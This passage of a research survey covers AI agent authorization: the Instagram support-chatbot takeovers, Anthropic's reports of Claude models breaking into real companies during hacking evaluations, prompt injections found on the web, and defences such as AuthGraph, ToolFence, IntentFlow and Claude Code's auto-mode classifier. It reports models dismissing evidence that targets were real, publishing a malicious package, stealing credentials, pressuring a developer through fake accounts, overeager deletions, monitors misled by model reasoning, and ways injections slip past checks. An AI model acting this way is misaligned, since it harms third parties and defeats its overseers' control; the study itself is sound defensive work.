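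The record describes a weakness but no attack. An attacker could have exploited the weakness by planting text that led the model to name a particular folder. A model could also have crossed the boundary by mistake, without any injection, and the fix covers both cases.

### The Instagram account takeovers

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot. SecurityWeek reports that they asked it to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, which let them reset the passwords. The affected accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior figure in the US Space Force. In a filing listed in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta said the breach affected 20,225 people. It dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May.

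Meta explained the cause in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The assistant helped people who were locked out of their accounts, and a user could ask it to send a password reset link to an email address. Separate code should have compared that address with the one on the account, but because of a bug it did not, and the system sent links to addresses unconnected with the account. Meta maintains that the AI tool itself "functioned as intended".

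The attackers were the assistant's users, and its job was to send reset links, so they did not need prompt injection. They asked for nothing the model had learned to refuse. In terms of the earlier refund table, the request was serious and its wording covered the action, but the speaker was an outsider.

Stack Overflow uses the case to argue that many companies never wrote their permission rules into software because they relied on support workers to refuse suspicious requests, such as a stranger's attempt to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. It argues that replacing those workers with an agent removes their judgement, and no later check makes up for the loss. The argument is plausible in general but fits this case only in part, because Meta had left the decision to code, and that code failed. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links, so the takeovers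 are poor evidence of a weakness specific to language models.

Stack Overflow's proposed repair also needs adjusting for account recovery. Its sample code relies on the signed-in session, as Quarkslab's repaired medical assistant did, but someone locked out of an account has no session to check. The system has to rely on something the owner recorded earlier, so Meta plans to verify the requested address against the information already on the account.

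Some owners had two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, so an attacker who reset their password still could not sign in. Meta's figure of 37 users in Nebraska excludes these owners and counts people whose accounts an unauthorized party probably entered. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of the logins may have been the owners' own.

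### Real companies attacked during an exercise

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, begun after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorized access, four of them involving the same organisation.

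Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The prompts presented a fictional scenario and stated that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. The test machines could in fact reach the open internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

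OpenAI's rule that a model should treat side effects as real might not have helped, because the rule makes an exception when the model is explicitly told otherwise, and Anthropic's prompts did tell it otherwise. Anthropic had the authority to define the exercise, but that did not make its description of the network true.

The run that Anthropic found most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5. In the exercise, the model found instructions telling a fictional company's new developers to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" if the site was real.

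Mythos 5 then dismissed the worry. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and took this as a sign that someone had staged them. It also treated the systems' 2026 date as proof of a simulation. Neither observation is good evidence. A model's training ends well before people use it, so it should expect an unfamiliar date on the real internet too. Mythos 5 never returned to the question, and when real security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

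The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

Two other models took part in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how each model understood its target.

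| Model | Runs | How it understood the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Part of a simulation, despite early doubts | Carried on |
| Internal research model | 1 | Part of a copy of the internet, then a real and unrelated system | Stopped when it realised |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | A target that belonged to the exercise | Carried on, after trying to abandon the task |

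Opus 4.7 recognized in the end that the system was real, but wrongly assumed that Anthropic had authorized the attack, because the real company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test machine. When Anthropic later reran parts of these transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. None of the prompts clearly stated which systems were in scope, and such a statement might have prevented the harm in this model's case.

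The early Opus 4.6 had made its own task impossible by accidentally disabling the intended target. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried eight times to leave the exercise, failed, and then looked for another way to finish. It attacked a third party's machine. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model described the machine as built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise the other 21%. It never suggested that the owner was an unrelated third party.

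### Whether the models believed it

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test software and operations. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and called that belief arguably reasonable. By September, Anthropic had revised this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now saw two faults in the models themselves, recklessness and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing).

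Much of the case for the change rests on resampling. Anthropic edited the evidence in the original transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points in it. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have weakened the attack. Signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but made no meaningful difference to its actions. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. The original transcript fits this pattern, since the model several times responded to a sign that the environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way.

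Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system. The results therefore contained enough information to be read correctly, and something in the long chain of reasoning biased the interpretation. When Anthropic asked about possible harm, the model admitted more if it was told that no outside observer would see its answers.

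This evidence counts strongly against an ordinary honest mistake, but it does not show that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. The model stopped when the evidence left no room for doubt, so the idea of a simulation had some effect on its behavior. The results are consistent with a model that continues if there is even a slim chance that it is in an exercise. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

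In July, Anthropic noted that only the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped by itself. It called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. When the company later reran that model from earlier points, it kept attacking the target in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

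Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the same reasoning the model had used to justify its action, that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. Other safeguards, which Anthropic normally supplies with its released models but had left off for these tests, would have blocked all three July incidents.

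Anthropic says in both accounts that a properly isolated network would have prevented the harm, but the accounts differ on how much of the problem isolation would solve. If the models made a reasonable mistake, better test environments would solve most of the problem. But if they tend to interpret evidence in ways that favour finishing the task, they could do the same wherever stopping means failure. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

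### Injections on the public web

No outsider planted instructions for the agents in any of these incidents. Attackers do leave such instructions on web pages, and in April 2026 Google published an attempt to count them. Its researchers used Common Crawl, which archives two to three billion web pages each month. They searched for phrases typical of known injections, used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand.

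Most results of a simple search were harmless because they came from articles that quote examples of prompt injection. The remaining injections included pranks, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone, and requests from site owners to add context to summaries. Some businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Other sites tried to keep agents away, one by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

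Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete the files on a user's machine. It thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing jokes.

The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google takes as a sign of rising interest among attackers. The figure is hard to interpret because the company published no counts. A rise from 50 pages to 66 would call for a different response than a rise from 50,000 to 66,000, though both are 32%. The search also depends on familiar phrases, so it misses instructions that are worded differently. The archive leaves out most social media, all pages behind a login, and the private emails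 and shared documents that office agents read.

The security company Forcepoint published findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page that contained a complete PayPal transaction for agents that could make payments, and another that steered payments towards a donation link. Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggested to its researchers that some authors were sharing tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

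Both companies counted injections on pages, so their figures are closer to a count of attempts than of successful attacks. They did not measure how many agents read the pages, how many followed the injected instructions, or whether any money was transferred.

### Rates, undetected cases and causes

Anthropic's disclosure comes closest to giving a rate because it includes the total number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about four in 100,000. But the total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it encountered a real company, and four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Both figures may be accurate, since the first comes from a large, mixed set of tests and the second from a scenario designed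 to elicit the behaviour, but neither gives the rate for an agent doing office work.

Dwyer's cases have no total. He suggested that people notice the mistake only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If Claude had approved a deployment he wanted anyway, he might never have checked who wrote the approval. Complaints therefore undercount the error and make it look more destructive than it usually is.

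Even organisations with full records can miss cases. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of transcripts from machines with internet access, including one that contained the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Meta took more than six weeks to discover the Instagram takeovers, although SecurityWeek reports that some of the criminals shared videos of the method.

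Companies also decide what to make public. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it.

Causes are even harder to establish, because a report describes one sequence of events and can't show what would have happened if one element had been different. Resampling partly solves this problem, but only a company with the model and the full transcript can do it. Anthropic has both, and it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. It has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate for an initial eight weeks.

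Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of attempts at the simulated scenario, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The company thinks changes in training explain at least part of the improvement. However, the newer models took those actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the replication, so their behaviour there is uncertain evidence of what they would do to a real company.

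In a separate incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

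## Benchmark tests of authorization decided outside the agent

In several of these incidents, the justification for going ahead came from the model's own reasoning. A check that runs outside the agent does not have to rely on that reasoning. Since 2025, researchers have built such checks for everyday tasks and tested them on simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and calendars. Most of the designs resemble the one by Sharma and colleagues. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into a policy, or list of expected calls. Other software then checks each proposed call against the policy. The published tests measure this checking step fairly well, but they rarely measure whether the policy was right.

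### Three designs from 2025

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from the model that plans the task. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes how it works. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model reads emails and web pages and extracts structured values from them. A restricted interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

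Progent is a language for writing rules about tool calls. A rule can set a limit on an argument or require it to match a pattern, and ordinary code then allows or forbids the call. Task Shield uses a language model to judge whether the agent's actions stay in line with the user's task.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, object that CaMeL and Progent check whether a value is acceptable but not where it came from. This criticism applies more to Progent than to CaMeL, whose interpreter does track the sources of values.

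The better documented problem is that agents finish fewer tasks with these defences. When Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the agent finished only 53% of attack-free tasks, compared with 79% without a defence. In their tests on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the right next step often depends on what the agent finds, CaMeL finished no tasks and Progent 7%, compared with 53% for the undefended agent. CaMeL took about 9 times as long as an undefended agent in these tests, and 13 times as long in those by Li and colleagues. Both groups were proposing a rival system, so a test by a neutral party would carry more weight.

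The evidence on Task Shield is weaker. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) report that a simplified version let through 89% of attacks. They wrote that version themselves because Task Shield has no public code, and they left out the language model that makes the judgement, so the figure is a poor measure of the original.

### AuthGraph: comparing the run with a plan

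Wang and colleagues built a system called AuthGraph. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check a conference invitation in her inbox, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to her calendar. A planning model receives only this request and the list of tools. It writes an authorization graph, which lists the expected tool calls in order and, for each sensitive argument, the permitted source of its value. For instance, the flight code must come from the flight search.

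The agent then works as usual and reads whatever its tools return. Another model turns the record of the run into a second graph, which shows what information led to each call. That model also reads any injected text, so an attacker may mislead it about why the agent did something. The checker therefore takes only the list of calls from the second graph and looks up argument values in the tools' original output.

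Suppose an attacker has altered a hotel listing so that it recommends a fake flight code and a web page for verifying it. The agent first looks at the calendar, which is not in the plan, but the checker allows this step as harmless. The agent then tries to open the attacker's page. A language model in the checker finds no connection with the booking, so the checker blocks the call. The agent then calls the flight-booking tool, as planned, but with the fake code. The checker blocks the booking because the code appears in the hotel search results but not in the flight search results.

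The table shows rates without AuthGraph and then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% | 54% → 58% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% | 43% → 44% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% | 55% → 47% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% | 38% → 31% |

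On AgentDojo, AuthGraph raised the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as many tokens. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 1% with the full checker. It rose to 21% without the check on tool names, 18% without the check on arguments, and 12% without a simple rule that refuses unlisted tools once the plan is complete.

Wang and colleagues point out that injected text cannot influence the authorization graph, because the planner never receives any. The formal independence claim therefore holds for the plan, but not for the final decision. When an argument's value is not in the permitted source, the checker uses a language model to read the source's raw output, which may contain text written by an attacker. Under the published prompt, the model must approve the value unless it can quote an injected instruction from that source. Taken literally, this would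 let the fake flight code through, because the flight search returned only genuine flights. In the researchers' walkthrough, however, the missing match counts as a detection, so the software may behave differently from the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also excluded two successful attacks among 60 samples from the AgentDyn results because the user had told the agent to rely on outside content. In one of their examples of this kind, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a folder. An injected line in a file there substitutes the attacker's address, and the agent invites the attacker. Wang and colleagues argue that the user chose to trust the file and bears the consequences. But the user asked the agent to invite Alice, not the attacker. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes only cases where the user asks the agent to follow whatever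 instructions the outside content contains, so it would probably count the wrong invitation as a failure.

No attack in these tests was designed to beat AuthGraph. An attacker who knew the design could try to plant the fake code in the flight search's own results, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the source check would then pass it.

### ToolFence: permission that tool output cannot create

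ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, applies an idea like Hardy's capabilities to tool calls. A model reads the user's authenticated request and the developer's tool descriptions, and proposes what the task requires. Ordinary code then issues capability tokens. Each token allows a limited number of calls to one tool at one stage of the task, and constrains the arguments. A sensitive argument must either equal a value in the request or come from a source that the token names. The agent may choose the other arguments freely.

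All tool output goes into a separate evidence store. Evidence can supply a value that a token requires, but it cannot create a token.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. The bill names BillPay. The resulting token, *γ*, permits one payment of $100 to BillPay. Another tool returns text from an attacker that tells the agent to pay Mallory instead. The name Mallory enters the evidence store and no new token appears. For any proposed call *c*, the monitor computes

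*g*(*c*, *γ*) = StageOK ∧ ToolOK ∧ ArgumentsOK ∧ (*κ* > 0),

where *κ* is the number of uses left and ∧ means "and". The call runs only if all four conditions hold.

| Condition | $100 to Mallory | $100 to BillPay | $100 to BillPay again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right stage of the task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments match the token | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
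| Result | Refused | Paid | Refused |

A list of permitted tools would have allowed all three payments. But the token protects the user only against recipient names that come from outside the bill. If the attacker could edit the bill, it would name Mallory as the recipient and every condition would hold.

A policy written in advance will miss some legitimate steps. When the agent proposes a call that no token covers, a separate model compares it with the user's request and may approve a new token. The agent must then propose the call again, and the monitor checks it as usual.

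Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks, and the attacker controls something different in each. These are the results for Qwen3-max, first without ToolFence and then with it.

| Benchmark | What the attacker controls | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool output | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
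| ASB | Tool output and stored memories | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | Several records read during a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

With ToolFence, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against any of the four models. In 85 of the benchmark's 629 pairs, the attacker keeps the expected tool and changes an argument, as in the example of the bill. Li and colleagues scored these pairs separately and found that a simpler defence, which only limits the agent to tools relevant to the task, was noticeably weaker on them than on attacks that need an extra tool. ToolFence did not show this weakness. With Llama-3.3-70B on ASB, removing the argument check raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24%.

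On 200 AgentDojo tasks with Qwen3-max, ToolFence increased the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, a factor of 1.63. The AgentDojo attacks came from six fixed templates. AgentLAB's attacks had been refined automatically against another model, and Li and colleagues replayed them unchanged. Nobody adapted an attack to ToolFence, so the result of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo shows only that it stops familiar attacks.

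### IntentFlow: a trusted source with the wrong address

AuthGraph and ToolFence both accept many values because they come from an approved source. Ameur and colleagues, who published IntentFlow in November 2026, ask what happens when an approved source supplies a value the user did not want.

Ameur and colleagues give the example of the request "Send the Q3 summary to my manager". If a web page contains an instruction to send the summary to an attacker, a provenance check blocks the attacker's address because it came from an untrusted page. But the agent could also pick the wrong address, `legal-team@company.com`, from the company directory, which is trusted but out of date. The provenance check would then pass the address, and the summary would go to the legal team even though nobody had injected anything. They call such a value trusted but unauthorized.

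IntentFlow adds an intent contract, a structured record of what the user authorized, including the action, the recipient and any file or participants. For each argument *a* with value *v*, it requires

Safe(*a*) ⇔ IntentAuthorizes(*v*, *a*, *I*) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(*v*, role(*a*), *P*),

where *I* is the contract and *P* the provenance policy. The role matters because IntentFlow is strict about arguments that determine whom or what a call reaches, such as a recipient, and more lenient about content, such as the text of an email. Here the contract gives the recipient as `manager@company.com`. The legal team's address has an acceptable source but does not match, so IntentFlow blocks the call.

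IntentFlow gets the correct address from a hand-maintained list of aliases, in which "my manager" stands for `manager@company.com`. If the user changed managers last week and nobody updated the list, IntentFlow would require the old manager's address and block the new one's. IntentFlow improves on the company directory only if the list is more accurate.

In most of the tests, Ameur and colleagues bypassed the agent and gave IntentFlow a prepared call, so every wrong call ran when there was no defence. The exception is the last row of the table, where a live agent decided what to propose.

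| Test | Wrong calls that ran, provenance check only | Wrong calls that ran, IntentFlow | Harmless tasks that ran, IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 synthetic attacks | 101 | 24 | 200 of 200 |
| 50 trusted but unauthorized values | 50 | 0 | 50 of 50 |
| 20 attacks rewritten from AgentDojo | Not reported | 0 | 15 of 20 |
| 110 attacks on a live GPT-4o-mini agent | Not reported | 0 | 48 of 50 |

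In the live test, the agent proposed a wrong call in only 17 of the 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. In all 24 failures in the first row, the attack changed content, such as an email's subject or the text of a file. An attacker could still turn an email that IntentFlow permits to the right person into a phishing message.

IntentFlow's median decision time was 64 milliseconds, excluding the model call that writes the contract. Ameur and colleagues wrote 42 attacks with full knowledge of the design, and 4 succeeded by hiding the attacker's data in a content field. They had already strengthened IntentFlow against these kinds of attack, so that rate is optimistic.

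All three systems have a result on AgentDojo, but the results cannot be used to rank them. Wang and colleagues report one rate per model, Li and colleagues averaged results across six kinds of attack on different models, and Ameur and colleagues replayed 20 rewritten tasks outside the AgentDojo environment. Undefended rates also differed, at 40% for GPT-4o in one study and 21.2% for Qwen3-max in another. All three groups used models well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

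### Errors in turning a request into a policy

Let *R* be the set of calls that the user's request really authorizes, and *P* the set that the written policy permits. A perfect checker guarantees that every executed call is in *P*. It guarantees that the call is in *R* only if

*P* ⊆ *R*,

that is, only if the policy permits nothing beyond the request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* makes a similar condition explicit, and treats it as something that developers must establish separately. If the policy is too wide, the checker will let through calls that the user never authorized. If it is too narrow, the checker will block her work.

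IntentFlow's main results do not test this condition, because Ameur and colleagues supplied correct contracts. They also told the system which documents contained injections. In one check, they had GPT-4o-mini write the contracts for 400 tasks, and no decision changed. They do not take this as evidence that the model writes accurate contracts, because the tasks were too simple for contract errors to matter. IntentFlow also requires sensitive arguments to be identified. When software inferred which arguments were sensitive in unfamiliar tools, it missed about a quarter of them.

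AuthGraph and ToolFence used real models to write their policies, so their results include some of these errors, but neither study counts them separately. The clearest example comes from Li and colleagues' test of ToolFence's checks on 285 unauthorized calls. A permission that named only the tool let 254 of them through, while the complete token let through 5. Much of the improvement came from blocking calls made at the wrong stage and repeated calls, which the researchers had added to the set themselves. All five remaining errors came from one task, in which the user's request gives the attacker's account as that of her new landlord. The token matched the request exactly, so an attacker who deceives the user before she writes the request can get a valid token.

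Cisco researchers El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026) measured the step more directly in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*. One model read a conversation and summarized the user's task, and then a model decided whether a requested tool suited that task. The researchers tested four commercial models on simulated conversations. The assistant helped the user honestly in half of the design, and in the other half it had secret instructions to call an unrelated tool while appearing helpful. The table shows the error rates.

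| Model | Unrelated tools permitted, one user message | Unrelated tools permitted, longer conversations | Suitable tools refused, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 10% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 20% | 2% |

These rates are high for a security check, and they come from stronger models than those that wrote the policies for AuthGraph and ToolFence. The rates may still overstate the problem for those two systems. The model that summarized the task also read the dishonest assistant's messages, which AuthGraph's planner would never see. El Helou and colleagues also scored the summary and the matching together, so an error could come from either. But their check used only the tool's name and description, and a policy that also had to specify the right recipient and amount could be wrong in more ways.

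*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* reports the effects of such errors in a complete system, where real models wrote the policies, called certificates. In 306 runs, the system completed no unsafe action. But it accepted a call that went beyond the request in 9% to 27% of the tasks with an attack or a mismatch, depending on the model. These calls became drafts awaiting review, so any harm depended on the reviewer. Rules that tightened the certificates removed the unsafe drafts but made the system much less useful. The researchers derived those rules from the same failures, and wrote the correct answers for their tasks without an independent check.

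### A request misread as fiction, or fiction misread as a request

The evaluations of AuthGraph, ToolFence and IntentFlow contain no fictional requests and no real requests in a playful style. This section therefore infers how the systems would handle such requests by applying their published rules to the office agent and its refunds.

Suppose an employee asks for a story in which the head of finance refunds €1,800 on order 4471, and the model that writes the policy takes this as an instruction to pay. The safeguards in AuthGraph, ToolFence and IntentFlow would tend to confirm the mistake. AuthGraph would accept the order number because it appears in the user's message. ToolFence's policy writer must find support in the request for any action that changes something, preferably an exact quotation, which ordinary code then checks. A line from the story's plot would meet that requirement. IntentFlow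 treats most values written in the request as authorized, even when the contract does not list them.

A wrong policy would not pay the refund by itself, because the agent would still have to propose it. The agent might correctly treat the task as writing a story, but the two models receive the same words and could make the same mistake. An attacker could also exploit the unneeded permission. If the agent looked up the order for realistic detail and found an injected instruction to pay the refund, the policy would allow the payment.

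The opposite mistake, treating a real request as fiction, is usually less harmful. If the head of finance requests a real refund while addressing the agent as a Victorian clerk, the policy writer might think she wants only a reply in character. The policy would then omit the refund and the customer would not receive the money, although ToolFence's reviewing model would have a second chance to interpret the request correctly. The mistake is more dangerous when the playful sentence contains a restriction. If she tells the clerk on pain of dismissal to leave pending payments alone, and the policy writer treats this as banter, the policy will be too broad.

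In the original leaving-party example, the request to pay approved refunds was serious, and the fiction was in a file that the agent found. A policy for that request would probably let order numbers come from a search of the shared folder. AuthGraph and ToolFence could then allow the refund, because order number 4471 came from that search. If the developer had marked the order number as sensitive, IntentFlow would block this refund and every genuine one, because their order numbers are in neither the request nor the contract.

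An outside policy offers some protection when the agent decides by itself that a real system is fake, as in the ledger example. A policy writer that sees only the request doesn't see the placeholder-like names, so it can't misinterpret them. It would permit the agent to delete duplicates but not to use the command that clears the whole table. However, the agent has to read the ledger to find the duplicates, so the policy must let it take entry numbers from there. A source check would accept every number in the ledger, so the agent could still delete the real entries one at a time.

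Researchers could test for the first of these errors with little effort, and without an attacker or an agent, because the policy exists as data before any tool runs. They could put the same order number and amount into a plain instruction, a story and an instruction written in character, and count how often the policy permits a refund.

### What vague requests do to each design

Vague requests are far more common than fictional ones, and each system must either block useful work or widen the policy later to handle them. In AuthGraph, the planner can allow an argument to come from any source, which turns off the source check for that argument. For a request such as "check my inbox and reply to urgent emails", it can also schedule a second round of planning. The planner then reads the emails before planning the next steps, so it is no longer isolated from attackers. A list of tools fixed in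 advance limits the new plan, but Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may be able to do harm with those tools. They estimate that about 40% of AgentDyn tasks tell the agent to rely on something it will find during the task.

ToolFence uses its reviewing model to handle omissions, and would finish fewer tasks without it. With Llama-3.3-70B on ASB, switching off new tokens reduced the share of tasks finished under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence, and barely changed the attack success rate. But the reviewing model is also vulnerable to long attacks. An attacker can spread instructions over several records to make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may then approve too broad a permission. Li and colleagues name this as one source of the failures on AgentLAB, where 20% to 38% of attacks still succeeded,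 depending on the model.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes a system that instead sends unclear requests back to the user or turns them into drafts. It also splits requests whose later steps depend on earlier ones. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them to her and delete the one she approves, the first certificate permits only reading. The system issues another for the deletion after she picks a record. This would also have protected the ledger, but the user would have had to answer a question that they may have hoped to avoid.

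IntentFlow is the strictest, since an unresolved request authorizes nothing beyond what it literally contains. It therefore depends heavily on its alias list. A simplified check modelled on CaMeL accepted only values that appeared word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 of the trusted but unauthorized values, but it also refused 16 of 50 harmless tasks because the user had named a person or a service indirectly. Even with the alias list, the strict version of IntentFlow ran only 14 of 30 harmless tasks in a separate test of requests to online services. Another version, which asks the user about unresolved cases, ran 28 of the 30 and still stopped every attack. Ameur and colleagues used a simulated user who answered every question correctly in that test.

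## Studies of approval by people and by a second model

People who work with coding agents may barely read the permission requests they get, unlike IntentFlow's simulated user. Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of those requests. Most were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But people who approve requests all day stop paying attention to them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Others turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 user reports to actions that ran with automatic approval.

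In early 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model decides on permissions in the user's place. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode. Because the second model interprets text to check permissions, its reliability depends partly on whose text it reads.

### Overeager actions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases of its agents misbehaving. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

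Some of the logged cases began with a very short request. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. Another agent got a login error and started searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that out-of-scope actions depend heavily on whether the prompt states what the agent may do. In their paired scenarios, Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt included that statement, but the rate was 17.1% when it didn't. Tests that spell out the limits will therefore make agents look safer than they are with ordinary users, who seldom write them down. The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for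 AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that rates were lower in OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing.

### What the classifier reads

Auto mode lets many actions run without review, including file reads and edits inside the project folder. The user can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' output, which the runtime removes.

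Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a deletion. It also removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A hijacked agent can still influence the classifier's input through the tool call it writes, but it cannot add an argument for approving the call. A separate injection detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to suspicious ones.

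This design would probably have helped in the ledger example, because the classifier would see the request to delete duplicates and the command to clear the whole table, but not the agent's theory about a training copy. In Dwyer's case, the classifier would find consent to publish only if the runtime had stored "Please deploy" as a user message.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with two other inputs. When the input included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript gave the agent's framing more influence. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

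The chosen design does not show the classifier where the agent got information that the user did not provide. If the user never mentioned job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. In the leaving-party example, it could not tell that the order number came from a short story.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the runtime stops and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

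### Why a subagent's task looks authorized

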